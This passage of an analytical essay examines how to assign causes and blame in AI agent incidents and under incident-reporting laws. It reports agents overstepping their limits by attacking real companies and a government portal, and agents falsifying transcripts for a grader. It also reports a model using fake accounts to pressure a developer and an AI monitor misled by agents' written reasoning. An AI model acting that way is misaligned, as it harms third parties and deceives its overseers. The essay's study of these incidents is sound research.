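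| Mythos 5 uses the credentials to enter the company's database | Yes | Yes, nobody had authorised it |

The open connection was a but-for cause of the harm, since the package could not have left a sealed environment. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The model's conduct was also a but-for cause, because the connection would have done no harm if the model had not used it for an attack. Replays with other models support this. When Anthropic restored the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 never went ahead on their next turn.

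The connection and the model's conduct are therefore joint causes, and the formula of Icard and colleagues may explain why people can agree on every event in the table and still weight the two causes so differently. With the values from the pen story (0.1 for an abnormal event and 0.9 for a normal one), each has a causal strength of 0.91 if both are abnormal. Someone who thinks attacking whatever is reachable is normal in a hacking exercise will instead get 0.99 for the connection and 0.19 for the model's conduct. Someone who thinks misconfigurations are a normal part of computing, and that a well-behaved model should cope with them, will get the reverse.

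### Anthropic changes its verdict

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. It argued mainly that the models had been misinformed and had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed.

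The September analysis calls the conduct misaligned because it involved biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. But it expects Claude to behave acceptably even when other protections fail, and by that standard the misconfiguration does not excuse the conduct.

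The best evidence comes from replays in which the researchers edited what Mythos 5 had seen just before it committed to the upload. When the edits included signs that the internet was real, the model said the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. The share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone ahead only because it was sure the internet was simulated, it should have acted less often once it had doubts.

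When a single line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Without that line, it went ahead despite its doubts. Acting despite a serious doubt about whether someone will get hurt is close to what people ordinarily mean by recklessness.

Some of the other evidence overstates the model's bias. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, without the context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. But the copies hadn't seen the prompt that denied internet access, and a reader who trusts that prompt has good reason to interpret ambiguous evidence differently. The researchers also asked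 the copies directly whether the results were from real systems, whereas the original model didn't address this in 27% of its actions. The gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

Telling Opus 4.7 that access was not permitted changed its behaviour more than giving it further evidence that the company was real. It already knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The original prompt had not said which systems were off limits, so the set-up deserves a larger share of the blame here than it does for Mythos 5, although Opus 4.7 never checked whether it had permission.

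In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that the internal research model had stopped by itself. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original stop may have been luck, as other agents' successes sometimes are. In another replay, the researchers gave the model an official way to end a broken task without penalty, and it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. The lack of an exit was therefore another but-for cause, and it belongs to the set-up. The early Opus 4.6 had an exit, but it was broken.

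These replays are limited because a Claude model invented the tool results in the longer ones, and every replay started from a transcript in which a model had already made some of its choices. These limits matter most for the July report's claim that clearer instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In September, the researchers added a reminder about scope in the middle of Mythos 5's attack. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder had come three turns earlier. A rule in the original prompt would have been hundreds of actions old by the time of the upload, but the model would have read it before it had committed to a plan.

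### A fault in the model that began as a choice

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably made the model more misaligned. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

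A verdict against the model is partly a verdict on how the company trained it, so dividing responsibility between the model and the set-up is not the same as dividing it between a machine and people. But Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show that the first version would have refused to upload the package.

### How outsiders divided it

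Most early outside commentary emphasised the set-up. Writing for the security company Sophos the day after Anthropic's first disclosure, McKerchar drew the same lesson in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* as he had from an earlier OpenAI incident, which he had seen mainly as a failure of containment. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reported similar views from other security specialists. Neither McKerchar nor Simmons had seen the replay results.

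The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reached a similar conclusion after the September analysis. The article describes one problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures, because one firm had built all four tests. The shared supplier explains why all four models could reach the internet, but not why some models stop at a point where others continue.

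Other reports focused on the models. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* warned that an agent can "mistake ability for permission", which fits Opus 4.7 well. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* said the models "went rogue". That phrase suggests they abandoned their task, but they pursued it much too far.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Because the access was deliberate, the misconfiguration cannot explain this behaviour. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because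 of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.

Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review led to a break-in. That rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves once it has found an open connection and lost its intended target, because nobody knows in how many of the other runs either of these happened.

### The Medicare portal and the late email

In quite different circumstances, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task was to research medical spending, and it broke into the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported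 that it accessed both public and non-public files. The government believed that the files included no personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The break-in again had two necessary causes, a flaw in the portal and an agent that would exploit it. But the task did not involve attacking anything, so this agent lacks the excuse that Anthropic's models had.

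What followed was a failing of its own. The dates come from emails and text messages that a minister released in parliament:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it (by 12 August) | up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge | at least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials knew | 9 days |

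The late email can't have caused the break-in, which had already happened. It does pass the but-for test for a different outcome, which is that the agency spent weeks unaware of the flaw and unable to fix it. An AI judge that looks for one decisive step in the agent's run would miss the email because it came after the run ended. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese treated the break-in and the slow disclosure as separate matters when he complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the disclosure. Whether the law required an earlier report is another question.

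Anthropic responded much faster once it knew about its incidents. It identified the first three on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, although it had not yet reached one of the organisations. But it was slow to discover the incidents: the earliest of those three dated from April, and a fourth, from January, went undiscovered until August.

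### Models that review models

AI took part in almost every stage of these reviews. After its first search missed a case, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of what such a search might miss.

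In the September analysis, models also graded the replays and the answers to follow-up questions. The researchers designed the graders and read flagged outputs, but there were too many to check them all. The researchers trust comparisons between two conditions more than any single percentage. This is sensible because a grader that is consistently too strict will distort both conditions in a similar way.

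An agent's written reasoning can mislead an AI judge. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, based on Claude Opus 4.8, would have detected the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, false information also swayed the judge, but it came in a note from a supposed expert rather than from the agent under review.

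However, removing the reasoning does not work in every case. The monitor would have caught the internal research model only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. Given the actions alone, the monitor flagged nothing. A judge might do better by assessing the actions before reading the agent's explanation, but Anthropic did not report testing this.

Outside reviewers also depend on AI. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of this only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*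 (2026) says they had to delegate much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to "often-unreliable AI agents".

The records were not fully reliable either. The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, because they wrongly expected a grader to read them. An AI judge that assumes a log is accurate could therefore blame the wrong step or the wrong agent, even if its reasoning is sound.

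OpenAI set the dates METR's investigation could cover, excluded its own response to the incident from the investigation, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. METR says the report discloses every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic has agreed to a METR investigation with broader terms, including access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

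### What an investigator needs to see

Developers have an interest in how their own incidents are explained. For example, a finding that newer models behave better helps a company that sells them. But self-review isn't always lenient. Anthropic's second review was harsher on its model than its first review and most outside commentary in July. Outsiders often can't check a developer's review, which is a more basic problem than the developer's self-interest.

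The framework of Ezell and colleagues shows where the gaps are. It divides the causes of an incident into system factors, which are choices in design and training; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information available; and cognitive errors, which are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The last category describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind. Here is how it applies to the Mythos 5 upload:

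| | Example in this incident | Evidence needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training without the exercises in accepting failure | Training records and change logs | Anthropic |
| Contextual factors | Live connection, no limits in the prompt | Configuration, prompts and network logs | Anthropic and Irregular |
| Cognitive errors | Treating real systems as simulated, going ahead despite doubt | The transcript, including the reasoning | Anyone, since Anthropic published it |

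A judge that reads only the transcript will mostly find cognitive errors, because a transcript contains little evidence about system and contextual factors. In the framework, those factors give rise to cognitive errors, which come closest to the harm. Such a judge would therefore tend to blame the model, even if it read the transcript perfectly. It could not discover, for example, that Anthropic had chosen between two versions of Mythos 5, which outsiders know only because the company volunteered the information.

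Ezell and colleagues also recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation requires it. In 2025, Anthropic deleted customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days by default. If the same limit had applied to its internal tests, no record of the January incident would have remained by August. Investigators may also need access to the same version of the model. The replays would have been impossible without it.

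The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a similar list from METR, which adds interviews with staff and the right to search training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. METR says independent researchers should ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them in depth. Many current analyses draw on far less information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes one approach in which language models infer possible causes from incident reports, and calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent".

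### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what often happens to people who work with automated systems. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system, even if that person had little control over it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where critics blamed the operators even though an indicator light had misled the operators about whether a valve was closed.

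In the Medicare breach, the staff who read the agency's public inbox could become a crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over. OpenAI's email waited there for almost 36 hours, a small part of the roughly three months between the breach and senior officials hearing of it. In the Anthropic incidents, no one was supervising the models live, so the blame might fall on whichever engineer left the connection open. Anthropic could also have checked the connection, and it chose the model, the prompt and which safeguards to leave out.

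One objection to Elish's idea is that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. A supervisor who has the time, information and authority to stop a system but doesn't bother to look deserves blame, even if the designers also made mistakes. Elish's label doesn't distinguish this supervisor from a scapegoat. The difference depends on what the person could have known and done at the time.

The idea also assumes that blame falls on a person, but in headlines about models that "went rogue", it falls on the machine. Blaming the machine might instead protect people. A model can't pay compensation or resign, so nobody may be left answerable for choices such as how to train it.

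### Review without culprits

In a blameless review, which is common in aviation and software engineering, reviewers look for the conditions that made an error likely. They do not punish people for honest mistakes, on the theory that people who fear punishment will hide what they know. Anthropic invoked this approach in July, when it said that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic was accepting responsibility for the repairs without making a finding about causes, so the model could also be to blame.

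The approach has clear advantages here. Without naming any employee, Anthropic admitted that it had chosen the worse-behaved version of Mythos 5. That admission is more useful for preventing another incident than a resignation would have been. Listing the conditions also led to several fixes, including live monitoring, new requirements for outside test builders and new training.

Critics reply that some conditions are choices, and that someone should answer for them. If no one ever faces consequences, managers have less reason to be careful the next time usability conflicts with safety. Many supporters accept part of this and exclude gross negligence from protection, but reviewers then have to decide what counts as gross, which means they are assigning blame again. A blameless review also can't settle what a company owes to outsiders, such as the organisation whose user records Opus 4.7 modified,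 because they never agreed to a culture in which nobody is at fault.

It is also unclear whether the argument about fear applies to a model, though there is a little evidence that something like it does. When the researchers told Mythos 5 that operators would not read its answer, it acknowledged possible real-world harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. The effect is small and need not involve anything like fear, but it suggests that how a reviewer asks a model about its own conduct can change the answer.

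The argument applies more clearly to companies. METR says it knew that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. But if even independent, unpaid investigators depend on an invitation, the company under review can influence the account of its own incident.

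## Incident-reporting laws: when a causal link must be shown

Most incident-reporting laws require a report only if an AI system caused or contributed to a harm, and the company that built the system is usually the first to judge whether it did. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that governments want to change this. If a company uses an AI judge to sort its logs and complaints, what the judge counts as a cause will affect which incidents regulators hear about.

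### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls. Providers must report every "serious incident" to national authorities. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists:

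- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider doesn't need proof before it reports. The amended law, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, requires a report immediately after the provider has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, a suspicion is enough. There are also final deadlines, which run from the day the provider (or in some cases the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the serious incident:

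| Type of incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A provider that runs short of time may send an incomplete report first. The deadlines apply only to serious incidents, and an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that wrongly concludes its system played no part may therefore believe that no deadline has started.

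The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The reporting duty in Article 73 will most likely take effect in practice on the same dates, which gives most providers time to prepare. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not obviously cover it, but the duty has little to apply to without the rules in Chapter III that determine which systems are high-risk.

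A separate duty in Article 55 already applies to the most capable general-purpose models. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the code of practice for these models allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm, but no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in unintended ways without doing demonstrable harm.

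### A wrong rating and a late fire engine

The Commission's draft guidance uses a but-for test. An incident is a cause if "the harm in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The words "in its concrete form" help with pre-emption, as when Suzy's rock shatters a bottle that another rock would have shattered a moment later. Without her throw, that particular shattering would not have happened. The words don't help with redundant causes, such as two systems that give the same wrong answer at the same time.

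The draft also gives examples of indirect causation. In one, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed. In another, a recruitment system discards good candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain. In both cases, a human decision comes between the system's error and the harm, but the Commission still treats the error as a cause.

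The medical example is of limited use because a system that reads medical images will often be a medical device. For AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches. The rules for medical devices would govern a report of the patient's injury instead.

Suppose instead that a fire service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls. A caller reports smoke in a stairwell, and the system wrongly rates the call as low priority. The dispatcher accepts the rating, the fire engine leaves twenty minutes late, and a resident suffers serious burns.

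If sending an engine immediately would have prevented the burns, the wrong rating is a cause. The dispatcher's decision to accept the rating is also a cause, but as in the Commission's examples, it doesn't break the link between the system and the harm. The provider would have to report the incident within 15 days.

Now suppose a prompt response would have had only a 30% chance of preventing the burns. Under the draft's test, the rating probably made no difference. But the Act requires a report when a causal link is *reasonably likely*, and it doesn't specify whether 30% is enough, so AI judges could reasonably disagree about whether to report such cases. If the resident had died, the answer would be clearer, since a 30% chance is a good reason to suspect a link.

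The draft has another limit that depends on norms. Under it, indirect causation should not include incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". If the fire service's rules required the dispatcher to listen to the call before accepting the rating, the provider could argue that skipping this step was an unexpected error. A regulator could reply that people often accept a computer's rating without checking it, so the provider should have expected the dispatcher to do the same.

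### Who bears the doubt under other laws

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), concerns compensation rather than reporting, so national courts decide whether there was a causal link. It treats software as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the person seeking compensation normally has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage.

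Proving that a defect in an AI system caused damage can be very hard for an outsider, so Article 10 of the directive provides two presumptions of causation. The court presumes the link if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. It also presumes the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the manufacturer's disclosures and the claimant shows that the link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

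Mondaq's *Defective by Design* recounts that, in a 2017 vaccine case, the EU's Court of Justice let national courts infer causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without a scientific consensus.

If the burned resident can show that the ranking system was defective, the first presumption should help, because burns are a typical result of a late fire engine. The dispatcher's carelessness wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the resident, since the directive doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's contribution. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products sold or put into service after that date. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for one.

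The American state laws apply to far fewer incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
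- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack. The laws don't define "materially contribute". In tort law, courts developed similar tests partly to deal with redundant causes. For example, if two fires merge and burn down a house, a court can hold that each fire was a substantial factor.

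The late fire engine would not be reportable in either state, even if the system were certainly the cause, because one injured person is far too few and nobody lost control of a model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires finding deception, which is difficult without an investigation. They object that these laws require developers to have such information before they report, when reports should help produce it.

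The laws differ more on timing. In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. Starting 1 January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident occurred or learn facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. A developer in New York therefore can't avoid the deadline by never reaching a conclusion. It is less clear whether a company has "learned" a fact that only its AI judge has processed.

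| Law | Who decides first | What has to be shown about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider | A link is established or reasonably likely (for a death, suspected) |
| Product Liability Directive | A national court | The claimant proves a link, or a presumption applies |
| SB 53 | The developer | The harm results from one of the listed events |
| RAISE Act | The developer | The same, but facts supporting a reasonable belief are enough |

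Doubt about the cause therefore favours reporting under the AI Act, often favours the injured person under the directive, and favours not reporting in California. The RAISE Act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, but this does not exempt the developer from reporting. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

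The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much the definitions matter. California officials said it didn't meet the state's threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

### Factual and proximate cause

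Courts in common-law countries ask two questions about causation. The first is whether the defendant's conduct was a factual cause of the harm, which they usually decide with the but-for test. The second is whether the conduct was a proximate cause, meaning that it was connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Someone who sells a car to a future bank robber is a factual cause of the robbery if the robbery could not have happened without the car, but not a proximate cause.

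In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts often decide the second question with a principle from everyday life: a later act breaks the causal chain if it is free, deliberate and informed. In one of their examples, someone drops a lit cigarette and starts a small fire, which is about to go out when a second person deliberately pours petrol on it and the forest burns down. The second person is the cause. If an ordinary breeze had revived the fire instead, the chain would not have broken. A very unlikely coincidence can also break the chain.

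The dispatcher's decision doesn't break the causal chain under this principle, because the dispatcher didn't know the rating was wrong. The decision would have broken the chain if the dispatcher had recognised the danger and held the engine back out of spite. Even then, the wrong rating would pass the but-for test if the dispatcher needed it as a pretext.

The principle has exceptions. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a house unlocked and a thief entered. The decorator was liable even though the thief acted freely and deliberately, because the duty to lock the door existed to keep thieves out. The same reasoning could apply to a developer whose safeguards are meant to stop attackers.

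It is also unclear whether an AI agent can perform a free, deliberate and informed act. If a court or an AI judge decided that it could, a model's decision to attack a real company might break the causal chain between the harm and whoever left the model's test environment connected to the internet. The people who built and tested the model might then escape responsibility because their agent was sophisticated. Hart and Honoré were writing about people, and there is little reason to extend their principle to agents that can't be sued or punished.

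### Whether proximate cause is ordinary causation

American lawyers have long disagreed about what courts do when they decide proximate cause. Formalists say courts are answering a question about causes, while legal realists say they are deciding who ought to pay and then calling the result causation. Joshua Knobe and Scott Shapiro argue in *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021) that both sides are partly right. Courts do use the ordinary concept of a cause, but that concept already depends on norms, as the story of the pens suggests. When a court holds that someone's outrageous act relieved an earlier, careless person of liability, it is making the same kind of judgment as the participants who rated Suzy as less of a cause because Billy wasn't allowed in the room.

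Felipe Jiménez replied in *Some Doubts About Folk Jurisprudence* (2021) that proximate cause is a legal concept, so its meaning depends on how lawyers and courts use it. On his view, the ordinary meaning of "cause" is weak evidence about the law, even if the two often agree.

The experiments give this reply some support. People count a rule-breaker as *less* of a cause when either of two acts would have been enough, but a court would hardly excuse a defendant for that reason. Irrelevant rules, such as the request to wear a green cap, also influence people's judgments, and courts are supposed to ignore such rules. Knobe and Shapiro may be right about why the doctrine developed as it did, but that doesn't mean courts should follow ordinary judgment in every case.

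An AI judge that shares people's sensitivity to norms might predict liability decisions quite well, but it could be a poor choice for Article 73, because the Commission's test is mostly about factual causes. It might name the careless dispatcher as "the" cause and close the file, even though the provider still had a duty to report.

### What regulators would not see

The judge's threshold matters even if it understands the law. Suppose a provider has 1,000 cases in which its system gave an assessment and someone suffered serious harm. The judge estimates the probability that the system was a cause, and its estimates are accurate on average:

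| Estimated probability | Cases | Cases the system really caused |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 |
| 30% | 250 | 75 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 |

With a threshold of 50%, the provider reports 150 cases and misses 105 of the 210 that its system caused. With a threshold of 20%, it reports 400 and misses only 30, but 220 of the reports are unnecessary. If a missed case costs M and an unnecessary report costs F, the provider should report whenever the probability is above

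F / (F + M)

If a missed case is four times as costly, the threshold should be 20%.

Reporting too much has drawbacks. National authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of each notification, and the Commission's draft warns about reports that require no action. Providers also have to investigate what they report, and if every doubtful case creates work and bad publicity, they may stop looking closely for problems. Some rules make reporting less risky for providers. Under the EU's template for general-purpose models, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Both American laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

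Missing a reportable incident is usually worse than reporting one by mistake. A provider can correct a mistaken report later, but a regulator can't ask about an incident it has never heard of. The report also triggers the provider's duties to investigate and to avoid changing the system in ways that could hide the cause, so without one the evidence may disappear.

Consistent mistakes do more damage than random ones. An AI system might keep underrating emergency calls about smoke, so that fire engines arrive late. If the judge misses half of these cases at random, a regulator can still see the pattern in the rest. If the judge always blames the dispatcher instead, the regulator sees none of them. Finding such patterns early is one of the Commission's stated reasons for requiring reports.

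GovAI recommends that developers also report near misses, in which nobody was harmed. This would make regulators less dependent on a judge's view of causation, since a provider can report a wrong rating without deciding what it led to. Regulators could also have people review a random sample of the cases the judge decided not to report. In the example with the 50% threshold, about 12% of the 850 unreported cases were missed, so a sample of 100 would probably contain about a dozen that should have been reported.

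## A worked example: one deleted database judged by five standards

The following case and all its numbers are invented to show how much a verdict on causes can depend on the standard alone.

A charity keeps its donor records in a database. An engineer gives an AI agent write access to correct some addresses. The agent mistakes the database for an old test copy and deletes it. Nobody has turned the nightly backups back on since the charity moved to a new server, so the records cannot be recovered.

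Let D mean that the agent issues the delete command, W that it has write access, and B that the backups are off. The loss L requires all three:

L = D ∧ W ∧ B

### Three standards that can't choose

Each event passes the but-for test. Without the command, the database would not have been deleted; without write access, the database would have rejected the command; and with backups, the charity could have restored the records. Replaying the run in a copy of the system could confirm this, but it wouldn't rank the three causes.

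Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an event came to being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. The event's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote could decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, each winning voter's responsibility is 1. For the database, each of the three events was decisive without any other change (k = 0), so each has a responsibility of 1.

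These numbers can add up to 3 because the measure doesn't divide a fixed total among the events. People seem to think about joint causes in a similar way. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the measure with a game in which members of a group counted triangles. The measure predicted how responsible people held each member better than a simple counterfactual test did. But it doesn't determine which of three decisive events to name.

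Someone who has to split a bill needs numbers that add up to 1. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, provides them. One adds the events one at a time, in every possible order, and asks how much each event changes the outcome when it arrives:

share of i = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of events already in place, and v is 1 if those events are enough to cause the loss and 0 if they are not. The loss happens only when the last of the three events arrives. The events can arrive in six orders, and each event comes last in two of them, so each gets a third.

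Research on agent failures uses Shapley values for much the same reason. Shah considers a failure that needs two bad steps. If one step changes while the other stays bad, each step looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about 2. If the agent chooses again at both steps, each step can look irrelevant. Shapley values average over all combinations and assign each step half the responsibility. In a test with a known answer, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that caused the failure and about 0 for a third step that didn't. The correct total was 0.91 rather than 1 because the run would have failed 9% of the time anyway.

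*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies an agent's Shapley value by how much the result would improve if that agent had performed normally. The full method, which has several other parts, found the right step in up to 36.2% of cases. Newer models have since done better on the short logs of Who&When just by reading them. For the deleted database, the product would be 1/3 × 1 for each event, so it wouldn't break the tie either.

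Shapley shares also depend on how finely one divides the events. A reviewer might split "the backups were off" into two failures: a technician turned them off, and a manager never checked. If both were necessary, there are now four equal joint causes instead of three, so the deletion's share falls from 33% to 25% even though the deletion is the same. A company that wants to reduce its own or its vendor's share of the bill therefore has a reason to argue about how the events are divided.

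### Adding norms, and then a rule

The normality measure of Icard and colleagues does separate the three events. Say an event's normality, p, is 0.3 for the deletion, because agents often delete old test copies, 0.1 for the write access, and 0.05 for the missing backup. Extended from two causes to three, the formula gives

strength of the deletion = (1 − 0.3) + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.70

The same calculation gives about 0.90 for the access and 0.95 for the missing backup. The last term, 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05, is the same for all three events, so only 1 − p affects the ranking, and the least normal of a set of joint causes always ranks highest.

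Now suppose the charity had told the agent never to delete a database, and that this lowers p for the deletion to 0.02. The deletion's strength rises to about 0.98, which is higher than that of the missing backup.

For the fifth standard, suppose 100 experienced reviewers each name one main cause. Without the rule, they split into groups of 38, 27 and 35, but with it, 61 name the deletion.

| Standard | Deletion | Write access | Missing backup |
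|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Normality measure, no rule | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Normality measure, agent broke a rule | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Panel votes, no rule | 38 | 27 | 35 |
| Panel votes, agent broke a rule | 61 | 17 | 22 |

The 0.02 is a guess, and the result depends on it. Icard and colleagues assume that frequency and rules combine into one number but don't say how. If the rule had lowered p only to 0.1, the deletion's strength would be 0.90 and the missing backup would still rank first.

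Quillien (2020) proposed a rival measure based on correlations. Its scores are far lower than those from the measure of Icard and colleagues, but it ranks the events in the same order, with or without the rule. In its simplest version, the deletion, the access and the missing backup score 0.06, 0.12 and 0.17 without the rule, and 0.07, 0.03 and 0.04 with it. The two measures differ in how much the rule affects the events other than the deletion. The missing backup's score hardly changes in the measure of Icard and colleagues, but it drops by three-quarters in Quillien's, although the backups were off in both cases.

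Even Shapley shares can be unequal under Shah's method, which compares what an agent did with what it would do if it chose again, rather than assuming the event doesn't happen. If the three values of p were the real frequencies of the events, the method would give the deletion 0.25, the access 0.36 and the missing backup 0.39. A rule would change these shares only if it changed how often agents delete databases.

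### Two agents, either of which was enough

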